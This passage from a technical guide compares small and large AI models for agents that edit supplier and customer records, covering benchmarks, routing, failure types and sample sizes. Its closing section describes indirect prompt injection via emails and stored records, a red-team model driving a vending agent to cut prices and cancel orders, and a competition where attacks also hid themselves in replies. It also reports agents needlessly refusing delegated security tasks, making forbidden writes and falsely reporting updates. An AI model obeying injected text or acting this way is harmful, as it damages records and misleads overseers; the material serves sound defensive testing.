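A company can also assign a model to each role in advance, so that cheap models search and a stronger one makes the changes. Quesma, a software company, tried this with four Claude models in Claude Code. Fable 5 planned and delegated, Haiku 4.5 gathered information, Opus 5 made the edits, and Sonnet 5 checked the work.

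Quesma ran the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, with five attempts at each. It solved 78% of the tasks for $1,178. It placed seventh and cost about twice as much as the leading entry, which used a single model. Opus accounted for 58% of the spending because it did most of the work, and Quesma concluded that a cheaper model should have done that work.

That conclusion makes sense for a benchmark, where a failed edit wastes one attempt in a sandbox. For supplier records, the editing role may be the best place to use a more expensive model. Quesma didn't test the same system with a cheaper editor, so its results don't show whether this is true.

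The test also shows how a role meant to be read-only can keep the ability to write. The scout's instructions told it never to change anything, but its tool list included Bash, whose shell commands can overwrite or delete files. The verifier's file had no tools field, so it inherited the full set of tools. Only the prompts limited editing to Opus. To make the scout read-only in practice, a company would remove Bash from its tool list and, if it needs the database, give it a read-only login.

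Quesma let the orchestrator decide when to call the verifier. Tasks succeeded 91% of the time when it did and 43% when it didn't. Checking probably helps less than this gap suggests, because the orchestrator tended to verify only work it had already judged finished. But it skipped the check on about a quarter of runs. A company could prevent this by having its software call the verifier every time. For record changes, the verifier should check the proposed change before the software makes it.

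### Routers and cascades

*Routing* means choosing a model for each request or kind of call, using a fixed rule or a learned selector. A router usually chooses before any model has tried the task. A cascade tries the cheaper model first and uses *escalation*, passing a case to a stronger model or a person when the first model should not decide it.

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTPERF02-BP02 Implement task-appropriate model selection strategies* advises choosing the smallest model that does well enough on the organisation's own tasks, and using public leaderboards only to find candidates. Amazon Bedrock, the company's service for running models, includes a router that predicts how well each model in a family would answer a request and chooses the smallest one likely to be good enough.

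For cascades, AWS suggests that the cheap model return a confidence score with its answer, so that software can escalate the case when the score is too low. The other guide adds more triggers, such as output that doesn't fit the required format or a response that the model marks as incomplete. It limits escalation to one step to keep delays predictable, and recommends tracking the escalation rate, because a rise can be an early sign that the cheap model no longer suits the work.

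Escalating low-confidence cases to a larger model works well for answers, since the software can discard a poor one before anybody sees it. When the smaller model asks to change a record, the software has to hold the request until it has checked the confidence score. If the score arrives at the end of the task, the records may already have changed by the time the software escalates the case. The larger model then has to find and undo any wrong changes as well as do the original task.

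The triggers also miss the errors that matter most here. A write to the wrong record can pass every format check, and the confidence score comes from the model that made the mistake. Moving to a higher tier after a timeout, as AWS advises, can create a duplicate record if the first model's write went through before the timeout. The tool should check for an earlier write before making another.

Learned routers had discouraging results in a benchmark called LLMRouterBench, according to Arize, which sells software for monitoring agents. Several of the ten routing methods tested, including the commercial router OpenRouter, failed to reliably beat using the single best model for everything.

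A company that puts a router in front of a write tool also has to test every model the router might pick. A fixed rule based on the tool is easier to test and audit. For example, the manufacturer could send every bank-account change to the same model, however simple the request looks.

### A small orchestrator trained to call larger models

Most systems with an orchestrator use a large model in that role. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small one, starting from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B. They gave it web search, a code interpreter, domain-specific functions, and several larger models that it could call like any other tool. For up to 50 turns, the small model reasons about the task, chooses a tool or model, and reads the result.

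The training tasks are unusually relevant to record changes. A language model generated databases for ten domains, including finance and medicine, along with tasks and a reference list of correct tool calls for each task. A run counted as solved only if it met three conditions:

- The final database matched the one that the reference calls would produce.
- The run had touched the same entries as the reference calls.
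- The model had stated the information that the task required.

An extra change that altered the final database would therefore make the run fail. The reward for a run $\tau$ was

$$R(\tau) = \begin{cases} M(\tau) \cdot P & \text{if the run solved the task} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $M(\tau)$ lists how often the run used each tool, whether it succeeded, and its cost and speed, with each value scaled against the other runs in the batch. $P$ holds the user's weight for each item. A failed run received no reward, however cheap it was. NVIDIA's *Train Small Orchestration Agents to Solve Big Problems* reports using only 552 synthetic problems and 1,296 prompts as training data.

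Su and colleagues tested the result, Orchestrator-8B, on three benchmarks. The closest to business records is τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools to help customers of simulated telecom, retail and airline companies:

| Model in charge | Could call other models | Score | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, without the training | No | 40.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the training | Yes | 72.3 | 27.9 |
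| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 46.0 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 76.8 | 52.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 77.7 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 62.3 | 18.2 |
| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 80.2 | 10.3 |

Training raised the small model's score by about 8 points and cut its cost by nearly two-thirds. It called GPT-5 in about 40% of steps. But it scored only slightly higher than GPT-5 working alone, and Su and colleagues could not reproduce GPT-5's published score of 84.2 on this benchmark.

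GPT-5 did worse when it could delegate. In a pilot on 300 difficult exam questions, GPT-5 had instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost, and it chose either itself or GPT-5-mini 98% of the time. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, passed 73% of the questions to GPT-5. A model's skill at a task is therefore a poor predictor of how well it delegates parts of that task to other models.

Arize reports a seemingly conflicting result from the AI company Writer, which tried 22 business tasks on six models and found that delegation worked reliably only with the two strongest. Those two scored around 0.85, compared with about 0.45 for the fast tier. Training could explain part of the difference from the Orchestrator-8B result, since that model was trained to delegate and off-the-shelf models are not. But Qwen3-8B beat GPT-5 as an orchestrator on τ²-Bench even without that training, so the evidence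 doesn't support a simple rule about size.

Orchestrator-8B's performance also depends on the models it can call. With a set of models it hadn't seen in training, it still beat the other orchestrators, but its τ²-Bench score fell to 48.8. The new set didn't include GPT-5, which may account for much of the drop. All the databases in this work were synthetic or simulated.

The orchestrator's tools include the domain functions, so in this layout an 8-billion-parameter model can change a record with or without calling a larger one. The paper doesn't report which model issued each call that changed a database. A company using such a system would need to log that to know which model made a wrong change.

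### Replacing a large model with small specialists

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that agent systems should use small models by default and reserve large ones for general reasoning and open conversation. Most calls are narrow and repetitive, so they use only a little of what a large model can do. The paper estimates that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than running one with 70 to 175 billion. A company can also adapt a small model with a few hours of computing time, for example to produce the one format its software accepts.

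The paper sets out a procedure for moving an existing system to small models:

1. Log every model call except direct conversation with users, including the prompts, outputs and tool calls.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove sensitive data.
3. Group similar calls to find recurring tasks.
4. Choose one or more candidate small models for each task.
5. Train each candidate on the examples for its task, possibly by teaching it to imitate the large model.
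6. Retrain the small models, and the router that chooses between them, as new data arrives.

By the paper's estimates, small models could take over about 60% of calls in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in the workflow tool Open Operator, and 70% in Cradle, which operates computer programs through their screens. The researchers based these estimates on their judgement of what the calls involve and did not test them by replacing any models.

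When the calls change records, removing sensitive data from the training examples can remove what the small model needs to learn. A record matcher, for example, has to tell similar company names apart, so it would learn little from examples with the names masked or paraphrased. The company training it would have to use real names and protect the training data and the resulting model accordingly.

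The examples also contain the large model's mistakes. The paper suggests filtering the examples by whether the whole workflow succeeded, but a workflow that puts a phone number in the wrong supplier's record appears successful until somebody calls the number. A company could reduce this problem by waiting a few months before using each example, then dropping it if a person has since corrected the change.

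The six steps don't include comparing the new model directly with the old one before the switch. AWS's guidance partly fills that gap with tests on the organisation's own tasks and a gradual rollout that reverses automatically if quality drops. But going back to the old model doesn't repair the records that the new one changed, so the company also needs to know which records those were.

Cost is less certain than the paper's headline comparison suggests. A company that runs its own specialist models has to keep the machines busy and pay people to maintain them, while a provider can spread the cost of one large model over many customers. The paper accepts this objection and says the cheaper option depends on the case.

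### What gets lost between models

Layouts with several models have to pass work between them, which costs money and can lose information. Anthropic's early research agents sometimes started 50 workers for a simple query. In Quesma's test, attempts with three to five handoffs succeeded 90% of the time and cost $2.41 on average, while those with six or more succeeded 50% of the time and cost $9.51. Harder tasks probably needed more handoffs, so capping handoffs wouldn't necessarily have raised the success rate.

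*The Orchestrator's Tax* (Garg, 2026) describes the overhead in one coding session with four subagents. Working in parallel saved time, but two subagents had to learn the same part of the code separately. When the orchestrator checked on progress, it received full transcripts of tens of thousands of tokens, which then stayed in its context. Garg didn't measure the cost of each call, so the account shows where overhead can arise but not how large it usually is.

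One subagent in that session also ran a command that temporarily set aside unsaved changes across the whole project while other subagents were still writing. Nothing broke. In the supplier system, the duplicate merger could similarly combine two records while the contact-detail updater is editing one of them, unless the merge tool locks both.

Lost context is harder to fix with software. In Quesma's setup, a subagent received only the brief the orchestrator wrote, and Garg found that special instructions active in the main session didn't reach the subagents unless the orchestrator passed them on. Anthropic had a similar problem with short briefs. When its lead agent asked for research on the semiconductor shortage, one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

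A vague brief wastes effort in a search, but it can cause an agent to change the wrong data when updating records. Suppose a clerk tells the planner that "Northfield" means the supplier's Leeds branch, and the planner asks the updater to change Northfield's phone number without mentioning the branch. Even a very capable updater can't recover that missing detail. The system could instead require the planner to fill in a form with the supplier number, the field, the expected old value, the new value and the document that supports the change. If the old value doesn't match the record, the tool refuses the write.

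Missing context can also lead a model to refuse legitimate work. In Quesma's test, Claude Code refused three security tasks whenever the orchestrator delegated them to Opus 5, but Opus solved them in all six runs when asked directly. Quesma suspects that the short briefs looked more suspicious without the original request, but did not prove it.

Splitting up the work also doesn't make every part easy, because cases of the same kind vary in difficulty. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues that agents break complex problems into subtasks so simple that a large model's broader understanding adds little. That may be true of a typical subtask, but some cases will still be hard. Suppose the record matcher handles 1,000 invoices, and 980 carry a tax number that matches exactly one supplier. The other 20 come from suppliers that have changed their names after a takeover, or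 from finance companies collecting money on a supplier's behalf. A cheap model that matches all 980 easy invoices correctly but matches 10 of the other 20 to the wrong supplier is still 99% accurate overall.

A rule based on the invoice data would divide the work better than a router that scores length and structure. The router would send all 1,000 invoices to the cheap model, because the hard ones look as short and tidy as the rest. Under the rule, if the tax number matches exactly one supplier and the name agrees, ordinary software can make the match without any model. The remaining 20 in every 1,000 can go to a stronger model or a clerk, and at that volume the price of the stronger model hardly matters.

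## Testing a smaller model on record changes

A model that updates records with 99% accuracy may refuse the other 1% of requests, or it may put those changes in the wrong supplier's record. A company needs to know how a model fails as well as how often. When nobody is attacking the system, the smallest models make more harmful changes than larger ones. The differences are much smaller among the models that providers sell for agent work, and a cheap model sometimes does better than an expensive one.

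### Six kinds of failure

An *unrequested write* is a change the task did not call for, including action on a request that the agent should have declined. It is one of six failures that a test should count separately:

| Failure | Example in the supplier system | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | The updater stores the Leeds branch's phone number under the Hull branch | Compare every changed record with the expected one |
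| Wrong value | The updater swaps two digits of the number | Compare the stored value with the source document |
| Unrequested write | The updater also rewrites the postal address | Look for changed fields outside the task |
| Needless refusal | The matcher returns "no match" for a supplier on file | Include plenty of requests that the agent should carry out |
| Partial completion | The merger moves half the invoices and stops | Check that every expected change happened |
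| False report | The agent reports an update that the database refused | Compare the report with the data |

A needless refusal usually wastes a few minutes of a clerk's time, while most other errors leave bad data in the records. A single accuracy score counts all these errors equally. It can also make a model that refuses too often look good, because a model that refuses everything never damages a record.

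### Nine models in a home-automation system

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, measured both kinds of error in software that controls lights, locks and heating. The model's job there is similar to changing a record because it has to pick the right item from a long list, set the right value, and do nothing if the item isn't there.

The software, an open-source framework called Wactorz, calls a model for five tasks: sorting the user's message into one of four categories, labeling requests about the home-automation software, turning requests into device commands, planning automations, and writing the code for them. The researchers ran nine models on 280 cases from a real household and a real office, which had different devices. A device action counted as correct only if the model issued exactly the right commands, with no extras.

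| Model | Message category (36 cases) | Request label (28) | Device action (116) | Planning (50) | Code writing (50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0% | 71.4% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.1% | 78.6% | 62.1% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 92.9% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 83.3% | 89.3% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 81.9% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
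| Gemma4 12B | 86.1% | 89.3% | 95.7% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma4 26B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.6% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.4% | 92.9% | 99.1% | 84.0% | 100.0% |

The Qwen and Gemma models ran on the researchers' own machine, and the Claude models ran on Anthropic's servers. On device actions, Gemma4 12B beat Haiku 4.5 by only three cases, which is too few to show which is better. Sonnet 5 is probably better than the local models. Sonnet 5 and Gemma4 26B differed on five device actions, and Sonnet was right on all five, but equally good models would still split that way by chance about 6% of the time. Gemma4 26B did significantly worse than both Claude models on only one kind of call, code writing.

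#### Acting on impossible requests

In 39 of the 116 device cases, the user asked for something the site didn't have, and the correct response was an empty list of commands. The prompt told the models never to substitute another device, gave an example, and warned that acting on the wrong device was far worse than doing nothing. The four weakest models still went wrong in very different ways:

| Model | Correct on the 77 possible requests | Acted on the 39 impossible requests |
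|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 59 | 26 (66.7%) |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 20 | 0 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 60 | 34 (87.2%) |

Qwen3.5 0.8B returned the same empty list every time. Qwen3.5 4B returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 possible requests, but got 20 of the other 21 right. By overall accuracy, a company would choose the 2B model over the 4B one. For supplier records, the 4B model would be safer, because clerks could handle the requests it refused, whereas the 2B model would often change some other supplier's record. (Neither is good enough to use unsupervised.)

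The results also depended on the site. In two groups of cases that named absent devices, Qwen3.5 2B acted on all 12 requests at one site and on 3 of 12 at the other. A company therefore can't assume that a rate measured on somebody else's data holds for its own.

#### Why a list of valid names doesn't help much

Letting the models choose only from devices that exist would not have prevented most of the commands they issued in response to impossible requests. Across all nine models, these requests led to 70 commands, and 53 of them (76%) already named a real device at the site. For example, if a user asks for a television that isn't there and the model switches off a lamp, the restriction allows the command because the lamp exists. At least 60 of the 70 commands came from two weak models, Qwen3.5 2B and Gemma4 E2B, so the 76% mostly describes those two.

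The other 17 commands used invalid names. A list of valid names would have blocked them, but without an option to do nothing, it would have forced the model to pick a real device, turning a harmless error into a harmful one. In the supplier system, a tool that accepts only existing supplier numbers will reject an invented number, but it will accept the Hull branch's number when the document is about Leeds. The matcher is allowed to answer "no match", but the company needs to test whether the model does so when it should.

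#### The live test

Kasnesis and colleagues then sent 46 requests to a live installation. A person judged whether the requested effect had happened, nothing else had changed, and the reply was true. Three cases ran into faults outside the models, which left 43:

| Setup | Successes | Cost of Claude calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 for every call | 39 of 43 | $2.47 |
| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 39 of 43 | $0.70 |
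| Local models for every call | 35 of 43 | $0 |

The mixed setup matched the expensive one at 28% of the cost. On the 26 requests for a direct action, it succeeded 24 times, while Sonnet succeeded 25 times.

The setups didn't fail on the same cases. When a user asked for the living-room lights to come on when the door opened, the setup that used Sonnet for everything switched on every light in the house. The other two setups replied that the room had no door sensor. In the offline planning cases, Sonnet declined only one of five requests that the site couldn't support, while Haiku 4.5 and Gemma4 26B declined four each. Five cases are too few to prove much, but a company shouldn't assume that the stronger model will be better at declining requests it can't carry out.

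The live test covered one installation, and its only judge knew which setup was running. The setups tied across 43 cases, which is too few to rule out a real difference of several percentage points. The test is decent evidence that a company can move some calls to smaller models, but only weak evidence of how often those models would make a rare, serious mistake.

### Tests on customer records

The closest test to the supplier system is Salesforce's *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), which has 555 tasks in nine areas, including retail, payments and customer support. A simulated customer talks to an agent, which reads and changes records through tools. Each task has its own checks, which may cover the actions taken, their order, the values used, the reply, the final data and prohibited changes. A run succeeds only if it passes all of them.

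The researchers ran 16 models three times each. These are ten of them:

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved in all three runs | Obeyed every prohibition (165 tasks, first run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 85.5% | 78.2% | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.3% | 73.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.3% | 70.5% | 92.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.0% | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.7% | 73.6% | 89.7% |
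| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.8% | 72.4% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 80.1% | 70.6% | 91.5% |
| Nemotron Super 3 120B | 67.3% | 51.0% | 95.2% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 65.0% | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 63.1% | 52.4% | 84.8% |

The three GPT-5.6 tiers were within two points of each other on average success, while the Claude tiers were about six points apart. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a cheap model, came first in all three rounds. Its first round cost $16, compared with $191 for Opus 5.

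For harmful changes, the last column matters more than the first. Haiku 4.5 broke a prohibition in 12 of the 165 tasks and Opus 5 in 11, so these results are no reason to expect that moving up from Haiku would prevent such changes. GPT-4.1 Nano and the smaller Nemotron model each broke a prohibition in 25 tasks. This fits the home-automation results, in which the weakest models were clearly worse and the rest were hard to tell apart. In the database-damage study, however, going from 4 to 35 billion parameters made no clear difference.

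Nemotron Super obeyed the most prohibitions but ranked third from last on success. It also made the fewest tool calls per task, so it may have avoided forbidden changes partly by doing less. A company that looked only at violations could choose a model that doesn't complete its tasks.

The test probably undercounts unrequested writes. Only 200 of the 555 tasks check the final data, and only 45 protect particular records from change. In many of the others, an agent could alter an unrelated field and still pass. The test also used one fixed agent design and included none of the Claude 5.5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, so it is better evidence about how model tiers differ in general than about which model to buy.

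An earlier Salesforce test, *CRMArena-Pro* (2025), is less useful here. Banerjee and colleagues point out that it mostly grades retrieval and answers, so a low score doesn't mean that an agent damaged any records. Leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when they received the whole request at once, and on about 35% when they had to ask for details. All of these tests use business data, so a hospital would need its own test before relying on such rates for patient records.

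### Damage from repeated editing

Some agents rewrite a whole document instead of changing one field. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well models do this with documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting ledgers, recipes and computer code. A model made an edit and then, in a separate session, reversed it. For example, it split a ledger into one file per expense category and then merged the files again. Any difference between the final document and the original was damage, because two correct edits would have restored the original.

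After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the scores for similarity to the original were:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 86.3 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 66.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |

Model tier mattered a great deal here, although GPT-5 Mini finished close to GPT-5. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest ones mostly altered it incorrectly. A company can detect missing rows by counting, but a row count won't reveal wrong amounts, so each error by a stronger model may be harder to find.

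About 80% of the damage came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points. Models often did several edits almost perfectly and then made one serious mistake, so short tests can miss these mistakes. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits, but after 20 edits, Kimi scored 64.1 and GPT-5 scored 48.3.

Giving four of the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered their final scores by an average of 6 points. Those tools let a model rewrite an entire file, which the contact-detail updater's narrow tool doesn't allow, so these figures don't predict the updater's error rate. They apply more directly to an agent that rewrites a long notes field, or one that exports a table, edits it and loads it back.

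### Predicting which records a query will change

An agent that writes its own database queries can also make a mistake before it changes anything, by misjudging which records a query covers. *MongoBench* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MongoDB, a database that stores records as documents whose fields can vary. A MongoDB query contains a filter, and a delete command removes every document the filter matches.

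Some filters match different records than their wording suggests. Suppose an agent wants to delete contacts whose "last checked" date is null, the database's marker for an empty value. The filter also matches contacts that have no "last checked" field. A filter for dates greater than null matches nothing, so an agent can't use it to find every contact with a date.

The test has 300 questions. Each combines three or four such pitfalls in a collection of about eight documents. The model has to name exactly the documents that match, and the correct answers come from a real MongoDB server.

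| Model | Working it out | With a sheet of rules | Running the query through a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.1% | 91.2% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.1% | 93.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 72.3% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1% | 95.3% | 92.1% |

The models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each wrote 100 of the questions, and they got 10%, 11% and 31% of their own questions wrong. A model that can write a query may therefore still predict its effect incorrectly.

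When GPT-5.5 was wrong, it usually named too many documents, while 63% of Opus 4.8's errors left some out. If a clerk approved a deletion based on Opus's prediction, the command could delete records that the prediction had omitted.

Running the query as a search first almost solves the problem, but Gemini sometimes changed the query. On 28% of questions, no filter it ran passed the researchers' check against the filter they had given it. In one case it put quotation marks inside a field's name, so the database looked for a field that didn't exist, and the server returned a correct answer to the altered query.

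Chen and colleagues therefore advise running the original filter and returning the result unchanged. In the supplier system, software could take the filter directly from a proposed bulk change, without the model retyping it, run it as a search, and show the clerk the matching records. After approval, the software would change only those records, even if others had since started to match.

The questions are deliberately awkward and cover only searches, not updates. The test included no cheap models, so it can't show how much worse a small model would be. It does show that a preview is still needed with a frontier model.

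### Why the final data should decide the score

Many companies grade agents by giving another model the transcript and asking whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this method with others on 2,160 simulated airline and retail conversations from τ²-Bench, with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini as the agents.

Without extra safeguards, the agents made forbidden writes, such as cancelling a booking against the airline's policy, in 11.1% of conversations. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for the shop, so it depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

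Two people then labelled a sample of 120 conversations and confirmed 11 forbidden writes. The grading methods handled those 11 as follows:

- GPT-4.1 mini, reading the transcript, passed all 11. With the full, unshortened transcript it passed 10.
- The strongest grading model passed 6. Given the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also failed most of the conversations that were in fact correct.
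- A comparison of the final database with the expected one caught all 11.
- A simple rule, which checked only whether a write had happened when none should have, also caught all 11.

The grading model seems to have judged the conversation rather than the resulting change to the records, and a polite conversation can still end in a forbidden cancellation. Repeating the grading would not have revealed this problem, because the model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it graded the same conversation twice.

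The simple rule can show that a write happened when one was due, but not whether the write was correct. Banerjee and colleagues give an example in which an agent took a $15.50 payment twice. The reply, the actions and their order all passed, and only the check of the final data caught the error, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155.

Comparing final data isn't perfect either. Im estimates that in about 11% of conversations it failed an agent that people thought had handled the task correctly, so a test needs to allow for more than one acceptable result. The comparison can also miss a broken rule that leaves no trace in the data. Im cites a study by Rabinovich and colleagues in which 8% to 17% of data-changing calls broke the airline's policy even though the final data was right. In the same way, an agent might change a supplier's bank account without making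 the required phone call to the supplier, and happen to enter a genuine number. The scoring software should check the final data and also check the log for required steps.

### A test for the supplier system

The manufacturer could build its test from the past year's work. For each case, it would restore the records to how they stood before the change, because otherwise the right answer might already be in the database. Ordinary cases alone would make any model look good, so the test also needs the situations in which models tend to go wrong:

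| Group of cases | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary changes, including some that a clerk later had to correct | The correct change and nothing else |
| A supplier that isn't on file | "No match" and no write |
| Suppliers with nearly identical names, or several branches | The right record, or escalation if the document doesn't settle it |
| Conflicting rules, such as an urgent bank change when policy requires a phone call first | No live change until someone has called |
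| A request that the system has already carried out | No second change |
| A request outside the role's job | No write |

The company would then run the test in seven steps:

1. Copy the database and reset the copy before every run.
2. Use the same prompts, tools, permissions and effort settings as the live system.
3. Run the whole chain from invoice reader to updater instead of testing each role alone.
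4. Run every case several times on the small model and on the larger one it might replace.
5. Compare every field of every record with the expected result, and the agent's report with the data.
6. Sort each failure into one of the six kinds, and count harmful changes separately from refusals.
7. Have a person check the failures, in case the expected result was wrong.

The expected results need to be set carefully because people can disagree about them. Im's two annotators agreed on only 75% of conversations when judging whether the agent was right to make or withhold a change. If two clerks disagree about a case with conflicting rules, the company should settle its policy before counting the result as a model error.

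Repeated runs matter because a model can pass a case once and fail it the next time. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 480 tasks in both its second and third rounds on the Salesforce test, but 30 tasks had different outcomes in the two rounds. τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, measures this with pass^k, the chance that a model succeeds on a task in all *k* attempts. Pass^k is more informative than average success for a role that handles similar requests every day.

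The company should also keep the test fixed. According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), a 2026 release of τ²-Bench changed the correct actions or customer instructions for some tasks without changing the tasks' names. The release also added a model-based check to the retail scoring. Scores from before and after it aren't comparable, even though the benchmark kept its name.

### How many trials are enough

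Suppose the small model makes no harmful changes in the test. If its true rate of harmful changes is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For a role that makes 400 changes a day, 20 days a month, the bounds mean this:

| Trials with no harmful change | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful changes a month at that rate |
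|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 236 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 79 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 8 |

A perfect result on 300 cases therefore can't rule out nearly 80 harmful changes a month. If the model made one harmful change during the test, the company would need about 475 trials instead of 300 to keep the bound at 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. Running 30 cases 100 times each gives 3,000 results but only 30 different situations, and a model that handles those 30 well may fail on the next one. Im ran 90 tasks 24 times each and, for the same reason, treated each task rather than each run as the unit when calculating uncertainty. For a cautious bound, the company should count each case once, as a failure if any of its runs caused harm.

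Each group of cases also needs its own count. If 30 of the 300 cases involve near-duplicate names and the model gets them all right, the upper bound on its error rate for that group is still nearly 10%.

Comparing two models takes even more cases. A company would need about 2,300 separate cases for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate. Giving both models the same cases can reduce that number, because only the cases where their results differ count toward the comparison. But when failures are rare, their results will differ on few cases.

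A company can collect cases cheaply by running the small model alongside its existing process without write access. Software records what the model would have changed, compares that with what the clerks did, and sends the differences to a reviewer. At 400 contact changes a day, this produces 3,000 cases in eight working days. Clerks make mistakes too, so a match doesn't prove the model was right. The reviewer can also check a sample of the matches.

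This approach takes too long for rare changes. If the manufacturer gets five bank-account requests a week, it would need more than 11 years to collect 3,000. Testing can't show that any model is safe enough to make those changes alone, so the manufacturer needs a clerk's approval or a payment delay whichever model it chooses.

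## Checking resistance to instructions hidden in data

The tests in the last section mostly measured honest mistakes. But the manufacturer's invoice reader opens emails from anyone who knows the address, and some senders may want to divert a supplier's payments to themselves. A model that handles every ordinary case well may still follow instructions in such an email.

### How text in an email leads to a write

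A model receives its instructions, the documents it opens and its tool results as one sequence of text. Developers train models to follow the user and treat the rest as data, but the model has to make that distinction itself and sometimes gets it wrong. Prompt injection exploits those mistakes. Researchers call it *indirect* when the instruction arrives in data, because the attacker doesn't prompt the agent directly.

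An instruction can also be hidden in a stored record. If the contact-detail updater saves a postal address that contains an instruction, every role that later opens the record will read that instruction, including roles that never see outside email. In the database-damage study, a planted support note caused about half of the losses on PostgreSQL.

The harm a hidden instruction can do depends on the tools of the agent that reads it. An invoice reader that can only draft entries can't carry out an instruction to change a bank account. If an agent that can change bank details reads the same instruction, the next payment may go to a stranger. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it trains to find these weaknesses, to attack a live agent that ran a vending machine in its office. The agent cut one item's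 price to $0.50, listed an expensive item at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order, all through its ordinary tools.

### A competition with 272,000 attacks

The largest set of tier-by-tier results comes from a public competition hosted by Gray Swan, a security company. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 15 involved coding, 8 involved operating a computer through its screen, and 18 gave the agent tools for areas such as shopping, health care and finance.

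Each scenario began partway through a harmless task. The participant wrote text for one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as the body of an email, and the agent then continued the task. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed:

- Software found the harmful action among the agent's tool calls.
- A grading model found that the agent's final reply met the scenario's criteria, which always included not revealing the attack.

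Nine scenarios used only one of these checks. The published rates leave out four pilot scenarios and give successes as a share of all attempts, including the three-quarters that participants never submitted for judging.

| Model | Successful attacks | Harmful actions that also passed the check of the reply | Implied rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 23.7% | About 2% |
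| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37.1% | About 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 41.9% | About 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | About 53% | About 16% |

For the Claude models, the last column is the first rate divided by the second, so it is approximate. This column matters more to a company that keeps records, because a changed bank account does harm even if the agent mentions the change in its reply. Haiku's rate in this column is about 1.5 times Opus's, compared with 2.6 times for successful attacks. Part of Opus's lead therefore came from replies that revealed the attack after Opus had already taken the harmful action.

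### Tier compared with developer

The four success rates match those in OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, part of the documentation for software that runs personal AI agents. OpenClaw concludes from them that the more capable models in a family resisted attacks better. The Claude results fit that, but they come from only three models tested under different conditions. Haiku ran with thinking on, which lets a model reason before it acts, while Sonnet and Opus ran with it off. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed successful attacks, 30% worked on Kimi K2 with thinking on and 35% with it off, so thinking may have given Haiku an advantage. Amazon's results show that a model's generation matters too, since Nova 2 Lite resisted attacks better than the older Nova 1 Premier.

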